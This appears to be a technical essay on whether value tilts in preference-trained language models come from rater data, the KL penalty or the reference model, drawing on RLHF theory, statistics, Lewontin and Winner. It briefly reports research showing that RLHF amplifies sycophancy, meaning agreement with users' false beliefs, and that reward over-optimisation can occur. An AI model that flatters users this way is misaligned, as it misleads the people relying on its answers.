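"Algorithmic bias", the term most closely associated with this argument, comes from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the procedure with a reward model and a KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues show that even with an "oracle" reward model, which represents raters' preferences perfectly, the trained model will generally fail to match those preferences. When the weight on the KL penalty, $\beta$, is 1, it would match them only if the reference model gave all valid answers equal probability, which no language model does. They call the mismatch an algorithmic bias because better preference data would not remove it.

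They call the extreme case *preference collapse*. If the reference model gives A and B probabilities of 99% and 1%, and raters prefer B by 60 to 40, training with $\beta=1$ leaves A at 98.5%, so the raters' majority view almost disappears. Replacing the KL divergence with a related measure of distance does not help, because the reference probabilities still multiply the result.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by generating two answers to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models often gave nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one answer, while the reward models' preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that length is part of the reason. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one. This also weakens the finding as evidence about values.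 A model can express the same opinion in countless wordings, and the opinion's probability is the sum of theirs, so one wording can be a million times less probable than another even when the opinion it expresses is not rare.

Later writers use the term differently. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) applies it to training with no KL penalty, where the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. Xiao and colleagues also discuss that case, noting that the model would always give the answer a 51% majority prefers, but they present it as the reason some penalty is necessary. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for a collapse towards the majority. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that developers add the penalty to preserve variety, yet some researchers hold it responsible for the loss of variety.

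The formula reconciles these claims. A large $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model's lean, and a small one moves it towards the raters' majority, until at zero the top answer gets all the probability. The penalty preserves more variety than there would be without it, but at the usual settings much less than there was among the raters.

### Corrections and their costs

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a reward for variety, the entropy, which is the average of $-\log\pi(y)$. The derivation above then gives $\pi^*(y)\propto e^{r(y)}$, so a 60–40 preference produces a 60–40 model regardless of the reference model's lean. But the resulting model does not produce natural language, because it gives some probability to every possible string, including meaningless ones for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

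They therefore apply the entropy term only to answers whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and keep a KL-style penalty for the others. The reference model thus still determines which answers count as sensible. They compared the trained model's preference between two answers with the reward model's, using a divergence that is zero when the two agree. The correction lowered the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Both models were still some way from matching the reward model, and the divergence does not measure how well they match people's preferences. With $\beta=0.1$, the setting that brought the Llama model closest to the reward model also had the side effect of raising the average answer length from 131 to 256.

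Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty in two. One part rewards variety, with strength $\alpha$, and the other keeps the policy close to the reference model, with strength $\beta$. For two answers, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p_y^{1/\alpha},$$

where $p_y$ is the share of raters who prefer answer $y$. Setting $\alpha=\beta$ restores the standard method. In the earlier example, with a 90–10 reference model and $\beta=0.1$, setting $\alpha=1$ would leave answer A at 45%, close to the raters' 40%. When the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, however, they got the best results from values between the standard setting and full proportionality.

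One reason, they suggest, is that majorities are sometimes right. Raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, and much of that may be random error. Exaggerating the majority preference would then remove noise, as taking a vote does. If 60% of raters pick the correct answer to a sum, a model that always gives that answer is better than one that copies the raters and is wrong 40% of the time. The amplification is a defect only where the disagreement reflects values, and the labels in a preference dataset don't show whether raters disagreed because of values or error.

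Rewarding variety can also make training less stable. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) rewarded variety without using a reference model and found that training often over-optimised, raising the reward model's score without improving the answers. Methods with a KL penalty stayed stable. This result is stronger evidence against dropping the reference model than against Slocum and colleagues' method, which keeps it. But according to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use the standard KL penalty in 2026.

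### The form of the tilt and its content

Like the DPO loss, the tilting formula treats the two sides of an issue alike. It exaggerates a lean that the reference model or the raters already have, so on this reading the data determine which side the tilt favors.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, defend this division of labour. They study the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their main theorem applies to any measurable behaviour $g$, such as taking one side of an issue. In the notation used here, training changes the average of $g$ by

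$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g(y),\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\big).$$

The behaviour becomes more common if it correlates positively with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference model's answers. If the reference model nearly always behaves one way, this covariance and the resulting change both tend to be small. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create one, and they trace the source to the learned reward. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, reaches a similar result for rewards that misrepresent quality.

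The amplification also occurs without a KL penalty in best-of-*N* sampling, where a model writes *N* answers and the program returns the one with the highest score. If B always scores above A and the model writes B 10% of the time, best-of-16 returns B in 81% of cases. A reward gap that reflects a 51–49 preference has the same effect as one that reflects 99–1, since only the order of the scores matters.

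But the split between form and content fails once each side of an issue has more than one answer. Shapira and colleagues show that a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change as the penalty weakens. In an invented example, the reference model supports and opposes a policy equally often. Every supporting answer gets a reward of 1. Of the opposing answers, 90% are clumsy and get 0, while 10% are brilliant and get 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would prefer the supporting answer in about 68% of random pairings.

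With $\beta=1$ the trained model supports the policy in 62% of its answers, in line with the raters' majority. With $\beta=0.1$ it opposes the policy in more than 99.9%, because the few brilliant answers outweigh all the others. The reference model, the raters and the reward model are the same in both runs. The data contain both leans, one in the average answer and the other in the best answers, and the engineer's choice of $\beta$ determines which one the model acquires.

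## The view that the question is badly posed

In the last example, the model supported the policy at one value of $\beta$ and opposed it at another, with the same answers and raters. The question of whether the data or $\beta$ caused the final lean may have no answer, for two separate reasons. First, developers can often write the same change to training as either algorithm or data, so the distinction reflects bookkeeping. Second, algorithm and data interact, so even if the distinction were clear, there would be no fact about how much each contributed to a lean.

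The geneticist Richard Lewontin explicitly made the argument from interaction in 1974, about genes and environment. In machine learning, Rubinsteyn came close to the general view when he objected, in the dispute over PULSE, that data and algorithm were not easily separable. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) only imply it in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. They urge developers to treat data, model and optimisation as "an integrated system" to make training reliable, but they do not discuss how to divide responsibility for bias.

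### One change, two descriptions

Suppose raters compared a supportive answer with an opposing one 100 times and preferred the supportive one 30 times. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels gives the supportive answer a 30% chance of winning. An engineer who wants the minority to count for more can multiply the loss on those 30 comparisons by three. If $p$ is the fitted chance, the total loss becomes

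$$-\big[\,3\cdot 30\,\log p+70\,\log(1-p)\,\big],$$

which is lowest at $p=90/160$, or about 56%. A colleague could leave the code alone and enter each of the 30 comparisons in the dataset three times. The loss then contains 90 terms of $\log p$ and 70 of $\log(1-p)$, which is the same expression with the same gradient everywhere. Either way the minority has become a majority. Whether the algorithm or the data did it depends on which file somebody edited.

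*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) works through the same equivalence for logistic regression, which has the same form of loss as the Bradley-Terry fit. In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that for every way of oversampling some groups of examples, some set of loss weights produces the same loss over the full dataset. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) classifies resampling under training data and reweighting under "the algorithm", but finds that they lead to similar solutions. Leaving an example out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, and *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) treats data selection as a hard version of reweighting. That may be why Ettinger and colleagues could describe removing easy prompts as dataset building for one model and as part of the algorithm for another.

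A Bayesian prior, which expresses what a statistician believes before seeing any data, can also turn into data. Let $q$ be the probability that a coin lands heads. A Beta prior gives each value of $q$ a density proportional to $q^{a-1}(1-q)^{b-1}$, where the statistician chooses $a$ and $b$. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability of those tosses:

$$q^{a-1}(1-q)^{b-1}\times q^{h}(1-q)^{t}=q^{a+h-1}(1-q)^{b+t-1}.$$

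The result is another Beta distribution, with $a+h$ and $b+t$ in place of $a$ and $b$. Statisticians call a prior that keeps its form like this *conjugate*. The average of $q$ is now $(a+h)/(a+b+h+t)$, which is the proportion of heads in a record with $a$ extra heads and $b$ extra tails. With $a=8$ and $b=2$, a statistician who sees three heads in ten tosses estimates 11/20, or 55%. Someone with no prior who added eight imaginary heads and two imaginary tails to the record would report the same estimate.

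The reference model in alignment training has a similar role. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) call the model before alignment the prior, and it has the same place in the formula for the best policy as a prior has in Bayes' rule. We can therefore convert it into imaginary comparisons. Suppose one laboratory uses the earlier reference model, which gives answer A 90% of the time, and A won 40 of 100 comparisons. A second laboratory, whose reference model is evenly split, could reach the same policy by adding imaginary wins for A. It would need 320 with $\beta=1$ but only about 10 with $\beta=0.1$.

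Adding random noise to the training inputs looks like a change to the data, while adding a penalty to the loss looks like a change to the algorithm. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, shows that they can have the same effect. For a model with one weight $w$ that predicts a target $t$ as $wx$, this takes a single line. Add noise $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$ to the input, and average the squared error over the noise:

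$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w(x+\xi)-t)^2\big]=(wx-t)^2+\eta^2w^2.$$

The cross term disappears because the noise averages to zero, leaving the ordinary error plus a penalty on the size of the weight. If the true relation is $t=2x$, the squared inputs average 1, and $\eta^2=0.25$, then both procedures give $w=1.6$ instead of 2.

In a multi-layer network, the penalty applies to the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, which measure how sharply the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. Bishop expands the output in powers of the noise and drops terms beyond second order. He shows that a remaining term containing second derivatives vanishes at the minimum to the same order. The equivalence is therefore approximate and holds for small noise, large datasets and a flexible network. In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995), he also finds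 close similarities between noise, penalties, early stopping and the choice of architecture.

Whether a model was trained on a reward can depend on how we describe the training. Tan and colleagues point out that any preference-aligned model can be described as the result of RLHF with a "secret" reward, given by the same formula that DPO uses to express the reward in terms of the policy. Suppose a laboratory only fine-tunes a model on handwritten answers, and the shares of supporting, neutral and opposing answers it gives go from 20, 60 and 20% to 45, 45 and 10%. Nobody scored any answers, but RLHF with $\beta=1$ and rewards of 0.81, −0.29 and −0.69 for the three types would have exactly this policy as its optimum. The only requirement is that the reference model gives some probability to every answer the finished model can give. Developers can also go in the other direction and move criteria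 from a rubric used as the reward into training text.

This last equivalence is the broadest and the least informative. The implicit reward is derived from the finished model, so it fits any model and doesn't show how training produced it.

### Where the equivalences fail

The most obvious reply is that the equivalences concern ideal solutions or the loss over a whole dataset, while real training uses small random batches. An example with a weight of three turns up a third as often as one copied three times, but pushes the parameters three times as hard when it does. The average push is the same, but Li and colleagues prove that weighting makes individual updates vary at least as much as copying, or oversampling, does. When they trained a model to translate English into Czech and Romanian, the variance in gradient size between batches was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with oversampling. The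 model learned Romanian, which had far fewer examples, more quickly with oversampling, though both methods reached the same loss given enough training.

An and colleagues constructed a case where reweighting and resampling lead to different outcomes. Their model has a single parameter and two resting points, at −1 and 1, and the one at 1 has the lower loss. The group whose data favour 1 makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the sample, so reweighting multiplies that group's loss by six. With a learning rate of 0.5, a reweighted run that began at 1.1 ended up at −1 within a few steps. A resampled run, which drew the groups in their true proportions, began further away, at 2, but ended up near 1. If the resting points stood for the two sides of an issue, the choice between reweighting and resampling would have decided which side the model took. The researchers designed this toy model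 to expose the problem, but they also found that resampling did better in experiments on classification, regression and reinforcement learning.

In large networks, weights on training examples can lose their effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one animal to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. The weights mattered early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the proportion of test images classified as dogs no longer clearly depended on them. A network that can classify every training image correctly doesn't have to trade errors on cats against errors on dogs. Removing some images of one animal did change the predictions, and adjusting the weights to compensate did not restore the balance.

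The first equivalence may still hold despite this finding. Byrd and Lipton suspect that the final solution depends on where the training examples lie and not on how densely they are packed. If so, three copies of a cat picture would lose their effect just as a weight of three does. The finding instead contradicts a looser idea, that extra weight on a few examples can replace a larger number of different ones. For a value tilt, tripling the weight of 30 comparisons is not the same as collecting 60 more from people who hold the minority view.

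Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of the effect. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that when a model has more parameters than it needs, a broad class of reweighting methods produces a model close to the one produced without weights, and that a small regularization penalty does not help. Byrd and Lipton had found that a penalty on the size of the network's parameters restored some of the effect, so the strength of the penalty probably matters. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, and the effect of the more extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four. Loss weights therefore probably matter in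 ordinary fine-tuning, even if they would not after unlimited training.

In a more recent study of pretraining, *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on seven parts general-knowledge text to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics loss raised the score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 27.7 to 38.6, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 31.4 to 32.3. Doubling the weight also improved both scores when the mixture was three to one. The researchers conclude that the loss weights and the mixture are separate controls, because changing the mixture alters both which text the model is trained on and how strongly it learns from that text. Most of the results come from single runs, and none concerns values.

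Someone who thinks the question is badly posed can accept all this. Whether weighting training examples has the same effect as copying them depends jointly on the learning rate, the size of the network, the length of training and the data, which is a reason to expect the algorithm and the data to interact.

### Why interacting causes have no shares

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), Lewontin criticises the use of heritability, the proportion of variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences, as a guide to how much a change of environment could achieve. He points out that if two men build a wall by laying bricks side by side, we can count the bricks each man laid. But when one man prepares the mortar and his partner sets the bricks in it, Lewontin finds it absurd to compare their work by the volume of each material. He thinks it is just as absurd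 to divide a man's height into inches from genes and inches from environment.

The tilting formula describes bricks and mortar. Take a reference model that supports and opposes a policy equally often. Let the raters be either evenly divided or 60–40 in favour of the policy, and let $\beta$ be 1 or 0.1. The formula gives these percentages of supporting answers:

| | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
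| Raters evenly divided | 50 | 50 |
| Raters 60–40 in favour | 60 | 98 |

Lowering $\beta$ adds 38 points when raters lean slightly one way but does nothing when they are evenly divided. So a researcher who holds the dataset fixed and varies only the algorithm will correctly find that the algorithm contributes nothing or nearly everything, depending on the dataset.

Scientists often try to avoid this difficulty by using analysis of variance, which measures how much of the *variation* in a population is associated with each cause. Lewontin objects that this replaces the original question with one whose answer depends on which combinations are common. Suppose a researcher surveys many models, half of them trained with each value of $\beta$. If one in ten learned from the leaning raters, $\beta$ by itself accounts for 3% of the variance in the tilt. If nine in ten did, it accounts for 73%, even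 though the table above is unchanged.

Removing a source of variation can increase the total variance, as Lewontin also notes. In the first survey, retraining every model on the leaning raters' labels would eliminate all differences in the data and more than triple the variance. *Diversity and its causes*, a later defence of his argument, raises the problem of which distribution should count as standard: a uniform one, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history has produced. For language models, choosing the historical distribution would make the algorithm's share depend on which datasets laboratories currently favour.

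Shapley averaging, a method from game theory, offers a way to assign shares anyway. It introduces the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. Going from 50 to 98% in the table gives:

| Order of the changes | Points added by the raters' lean | Points added by the lower $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raters first | 10 | 38 |
| $\beta$ first | 48 | 0 |
| Average | 29 | 19 |

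The averages are not real shares, even though they add up to the full 48 points. They would be the same if the raters' lean always added 29 points and the lower $\beta$ always added 19, with no interaction. The two cases call for different decisions, because raising $\beta$ back to 1 would remove 19 points in the hypothetical case and 38 in the original one. The averages also don't show that a low $\beta$ has no effect when the raters are evenly divided.

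Lewontin makes one exception. If each cause has the same effect whatever the state of the other, the effects simply add up and shares make sense. Part of the tilting formula is like this once we take logarithms:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With the 90–10 reference model, raters who give A 40%, and $\beta=1$, the reference model contributes 2.20 to the log odds and the raters contribute −0.41. We can therefore say how much came from each, as long as $\beta$ stays fixed and we measure the tilt in log odds. But $\beta$ and the raters' preference are multiplied together, so splitting their product into a share for each makes no more sense than splitting a room's area into a share for length and a share for width. The question is therefore badly posed for the labels and the setting that amplifies them,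 which is the pair people argue about most, but not for some other pairs of causes.

### Apportioning a tilt and intervening on it

Lewontin thought interacting causes could still be studied usefully, and he recommended studying the *norm of reaction*, which lists the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. The two-by-two table of raters and $\beta$ is a small norm of reaction for a tilt. It shows the effect of replacing the raters, $\beta$, or both.

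The philosopher Robert Northcott develops this reply in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (2008). He defines the strength of a cause as

$$E(C_1\ \&\ W)-E(C_0\ \&\ W),$$

where $E$ is the level of the effect, $C_1$ the actual state of the cause, $C_0$ a stated alternative and $W$ the background, which stays the same. In his invented data on plant heights, the analysis of variance makes fertiliser look far more important than breed, by 5,400 to 150. But a farmer who can afford either slightly better fertiliser or a complete change to the best breed would gain 3 units of height from the fertiliser and 5 from the breed. Which cause is stronger depends on the alternatives on offer.

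*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) reports a widely accepted view that credit can't be divided between genes and environment in a single case. Northcott disagrees, provided that we specify what each cause is being compared with. For the model that supports the policy 98% of the time, the raters' lean raises support by 48 points compared with evenly divided raters, and $\beta=0.1$ raises it by 38 points compared with $\beta=1$. These differences add up to 86 points, although the model is only 48 points from an even split, because they come from separate comparisons and are not parts of one total.

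A developer who wants to reduce the tilt needs these two numbers. If the developer can't afford new raters, setting $\beta$ to 1 lowers support to 60%. Hiring evenly divided raters would lower it to 50%, whatever the value of $\beta$. The argument from interchangeability does not affect this, because the developer can ask about a particular setting or set of labels without deciding which of them counts as the algorithm.

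Such answers hold only for the stated background. As Northcott notes, even a norm of reaction may stop being a reliable guide when conditions outside it change, and a different reference model would alter every number in the table. Factorial experiments, which train a separate model for each combination, can fill in more of the table for real systems. They still leave a gap between observing that a trait differs, as it might between plant varieties or locations, and identifying the measurable factors behind the difference. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, thinks Lewontin's own examples obscure this gap. Similarly, a laboratory that replaces a whole preference dataset and sees the tilt disappear has learned that something in the old dataset mattered, but it may not know whether that was the labels, the prompts or the answers the raters had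 to choose from.

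## What it takes for a value tilt to count as structural

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Langdon Winner (1980) separates technologies whose political effects depend on a changeable design from technologies that seem to require a particular arrangement of power. His best-known example of a changeable design is a set of overpasses on Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb, too low for a twelve-foot bus. Relying on a biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner writes that Moses wanted them low to keep buses, and with them poor and black passengers, off his parkways. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts*, rejects the story as false. Winner's distinction doesn't depend on the story, because a taller bridge would carry the same cars and also let buses through.

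Winner calls technologies of the other kind inherently political. His clearest case is the atom bomb, which he argues is so lethal that any state that owns one, whether a democracy or a dictatorship, must put it under a rigid, centralised chain of command.

The main objection is that people in charge may have imposed such an arrangement for their own purposes and then called it a technical necessity. Large factories usually have a hierarchy of managers, but critics cite car-assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as evidence that other arrangements work. Winner leaves that dispute open. He concedes that nothing is "required" in an absolute sense and says he means practical necessity. Even the bomb needs its chain of command only if its owners want to prevent unpredictable use. He adds that a ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, but a ship at the dock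 needs only a caretaker. A claim that a technology requires something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the purpose and conditions.

### Three tests

A value tilt is structural if it persists when developers change the replaceable inputs, but this definition doesn't specify which changes count. Let $t(m,d)$ be the tilt that a training method $m$ produces from inputs $d$ (the labels, raters and prompts), where positive values mean a lean towards one named side. There are at least three ways to make the definition precise.

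On the *strict* test, a tilt is structural if $t(m,d)>0$ for every possible $d$. A single counterexample refutes the claim, even if it involves hypothetical raters.

The *practical* test requires $t(m,d)>0$ only for inputs that developers could realistically obtain. In the earlier DPO example with $\beta=1$, the reference model's own lean kept support for immigration at 61% even after every label was reversed. That tilt would pass the practical test if real raters never leaned more strongly, in either direction, than the raters in the example. It would fail the strict test, because the lean disappears once the supportive share falls to about 40% among winners and rises to about 60% among losers. The practical result also depends on the developer's budget. A laboratory that can only use public datasets may be unable to remove a tilt that a richer one could remove by hiring its own raters.

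The *conventional* test changes the method instead of the inputs. A tilt passes if it follows from a default setting that developers could replace, with known trade-offs, but seldom do. Winner describes how such defaults take hold. People have the most freedom when they first introduce a technique, and later their choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit. A tilt that developers could switch off can still count as structural, because someone who controls only the inputs, such as the manager of a team of raters, cannot switch it off. A tilt can pass both the practical and the conventional test, since the first concerns the inputs and the second the method.

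### Some tilt and the same tilt

Arguments for structural tilts often slide from "every method has some tilt" to "this method always tilts towards the same values". Write $t_v(m,d)$ for the lean towards a particular value $v$. The two claims are then

$$\forall m\;\forall d\;\exists v:\;t_v(m,d)>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists v\;\forall d:\;t_v(m,d)>0 .$$

The formula on the left means that any method with any inputs produces a lean towards some value. The formula on the right means that one method $m$ leans towards the same value whatever the inputs. The formulas differ in the order of "every" and "some". Similarly, every train leaving a station goes to some town, but the trains need not all go to the same town.

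The mismatch that Xiao and colleagues found between trained models and raters' preferences is easy to misread in this way, because it nearly always occurs but its direction depends on the reference model's lean.

Whether a tilt has the same direction in every run also depends on how we describe the direction. If training exaggerates the raters' majority preference, it tilts the model towards the majority in every run, but towards more immigration only when most raters want more immigration. Anyone who claims a structural tilt should therefore say which values it favours before testing the claim.

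### Whether algorithms can be free of values

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that learning algorithms people use for real decisions could not be free of values, even if a superhuman engineer built them. She starts from the fact that a finite set of data always fits more than one conclusion. Suppose raters preferred the longer answer in ten comparisons, and the longer answer was also the more polite one each time. The data fit a preference for length and a preference for politeness equally well. An algorithm can choose between them only with a further assumption, which Johnson calls a canon of inference, and no single canon suits every problem.

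Johnson argues, following the philosopher Helen Longino, that engineers cannot keep algorithms value-free by using only *epistemic* canons, those that aim at truth, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity. Preferring these canons to others, such as novelty or usefulness for human needs, is itself a decision that depends on social and political aims.

Johnson adds that even a preference for simplicity can bring in values from its surroundings. American regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that ignored average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, research showed that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should. In Johnson's view, researchers had simplified by treating the male body as the standard.

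Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks the step from incomplete data to social values is too quick, because an assumption can also come from knowledge of the subject. His example is a network for reading handwritten digits that LeCun and colleagues built in 1989. It applied the same detectors of visual features all over the image because a feature worth detecting in one place is probably worth detecting elsewhere, which is a reason concerned with truth. But Sterkenburg does not conclude that algorithms are value-free. The same network used squared error as its loss partly for convenience, since the training procedure needed a function with well-behaved derivatives. He leaves open whether such convenience belongs with social and ethical values.

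Sikorski and Liu (2025) defend the possibility of value-free science in *Non‑epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*. Their example is Robot Scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, designs and conducts experiments, and interprets the results. They argue that only epistemic values enter its construction and testing of hypotheses. Their argument is hard to extend to preference training because an experiment can count against a hypothesis about nature but cannot show that a rater was wrong to prefer a neutral answer on abortion.

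Sikorski and Liu also reject an argument from mathematics. Dotan, in *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, uses the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that choosing between theories always involves non-epistemic values. In the version of the theorem that Sterkenburg accepts, every learning algorithm does badly in some possible situation. For example, an algorithm that sees the correct answers to three yes-or-no questions and guesses yes for the fourth fails if the answer is no, while one that guesses no fails if the answer is yes. But the theorem does not identify one situation that defeats every algorithm, and it concerns errors rather than moral or political values. Dotan also relies on a stronger claim, that all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy. As Sterkenburg explains, this follows only if we treat all possible worlds as equally likely, which amounts to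 assuming that the three known answers reveal nothing about the fourth.

Even if Johnson is right, her conclusion is about the reasons people choose a method, while a value tilt is a measured lean in what the trained model writes. Either can occur without the other. Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester shows how a lopsided result can arise without anybody wanting it. According to the researchers he cites, the developers did not want to concentrate the industry, but after the machine arrived, the number of California growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Johnson's argument is a reason to look for tilts in any method, but we can't infer from it which way they lean or whether they would pass any of the three tests.

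### A reward for length

An invented case shows how the tests work. Suppose engineers find their model's answers too curt, so they add points for length to the reward model's score. On a contested question the model gives either a balanced answer of 250 words, which explains both sides, or a one-sided answer of 150 words. The reference model gives each kind equally often. If $p$ is the share of raters who prefer the balanced answer and $b$ is the bonus for its extra 100 words, the tilting formula gives

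$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{balanced})}{\pi^*(\text{one-sided})}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{b}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the model gives balanced answers this often:

| Raters preferring the balanced answer | No bonus | $b=0.1$ | $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 5% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 98% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Suppose the developer can hire raters only from this range. The tilt towards balanced answers then passes the practical test with the large bonus, because it appears in every row, but fails with the small bonus, because raters in the top row reverse it. $\beta$ affects the strength of the tilt but not its direction, since it amplifies the raters' preference and the bonus alike.

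Neither bonus passes the strict test. Raters' preferences outweigh the small bonus when more than 52.5% of raters prefer the one-sided answer, and the large bonus when more than 73% do. Prompts can also cancel the bonus. If every prompt requires exactly 200 words and the model complies, both answers earn the same length bonus.

There is a weaker claim that does hold for all raters. In every row, the bonus raises the share of balanced answers above what it would otherwise have been. More generally, if $L$ is the length of an answer and $c$ the number of points per word, the best policy satisfies

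$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{dc}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(L)}{\beta}.$$

Because a variance is never negative, a larger bonus lengthens the average answer whenever the policy's answers differ in length, and never shortens it. The bonus has this effect even when raters' preference for shorter answers outweighs it. People who disagree about whether a method has a structural tilt may be talking about different things, some about this effect and others about the finished model.

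The bonus pushes towards balanced answers on most issues, because explaining two positions usually takes more words than explaining one. It would favour supporters of immigration only if answers on their side happened to be longer, and a different set of prompts could reverse that.

### Who could remove the tilt

The engineers could also delete the bonus, but they would have to train the model again, and the curt answers might return. If they keep the bonus only because it came with code that everybody uses, the tilt passes the conventional test, however large the bonus is.

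Changing the raters would be enough to remove the tilt only if the bonus were small, and even then a small error in recruiting could replace one tilt with another. With $b=0.1$, the model becomes evenly split if 47.5% of raters prefer the balanced answer, but if 45% do, it gives balanced answers only 27% of the time. With $b=1$, no available raters would help, and whoever controls the reward would have to remove the tilt. That doesn't settle who deserves the blame, which Stinson argues is a separate question from where a bias arises.

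A tilt can also become harder to remove over time. Suppose the company uses the model with 73% balanced answers as the reference model for its next version. If the engineers then delete the bonus and hire evenly divided raters, the formula still gives 73%, because the old tilt is now part of the reference model. To remove it, they would have to go back to an earlier model or find raters who lean the other way.

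A regulator who wanted to reduce such tilts would face the same difficulty. Suppose 60% of a company's raters prefer balanced answers, and a new rule requires an even split. If the company complied fully, the share of balanced answers would fall from 99.4% to 73% with the small bonus, but it would stay above 99.9% with the large one.

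## Experiments that change only the data, only the algorithm or only the base model

To find out whether a bias is structural, researchers have to train a model twice, changing only the raters, only the answers or only the loss function between runs. Formulas can only predict what would happen in an ideal run. Few researchers have made such comparisons with real language models, and some who meant to change one thing also changed others.

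### An early ranking by benchmark scores

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 that had already gone through SFT. They varied four parts of preference training in turn and scored each model on 11 benchmarks.

| Part varied | Comparison | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | worst and best of 14 datasets, all with DPO | 51.5 and 61.0 |
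| Algorithm | DPO and PPO on the same five datasets | PPO higher by 0.7 |
| Reward model | 13 and 70 billion parameters | 62.2 and 62.8 |
| Prompts for PPO | general prompts, and a mix with more mathematics and code | 62.8 and 62.4 |

They concluded that the data matters most for performance, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. This ranking depends on the alternatives they compared and on the starting model. They compared fourteen datasets, some of which made the model worse, but only two algorithms, both good ones, so the choice of data had more room to make a large difference. The prompts ranked last, but when the researchers repeated that comparison with Llama 3 8B, the mixed prompts lowered the average by 6.9 points, from 65.8 to 58.9.

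Their safety scores come closest to measuring values. PPO beat DPO on safety by an average of 2.3 points, but nearly all of that came from one dataset, the 2023 votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). Training on those votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets the two algorithms were within a point of each other, so an engineer who had tested only those four would have concluded that the choice of algorithm doesn't affect safety.

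### Replacing the fine-tuning data

Bhatia and colleagues measured stances instead of benchmark scores. They took 550 questions from PRISM, a dataset whose contributors live in 75 countries, and left out purely factual ones, such as a question about the current immigration rate. GPT-4o classified the answers. As a check, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify 25,000 of them too, and the two models agreed on 93%.

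They began with four pretrained models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion, and trained each with SFT on one of two datasets. WildChat's training set has about 256,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Alpaca has about 47,000 examples that an older OpenAI model generated from a small set written by people. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither is meant to teach opinions.

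To estimate the stance of each dataset, the researchers retrieved the examples most similar to their test questions and classified them the same way as the models' answers. In WildChat, 72.3% of the retrieved examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Training shifted the models' answers toward the stance of the data. On immigration, the WildChat data raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. The Alpaca data raised the neutral share by one point and the supportive share by 15.

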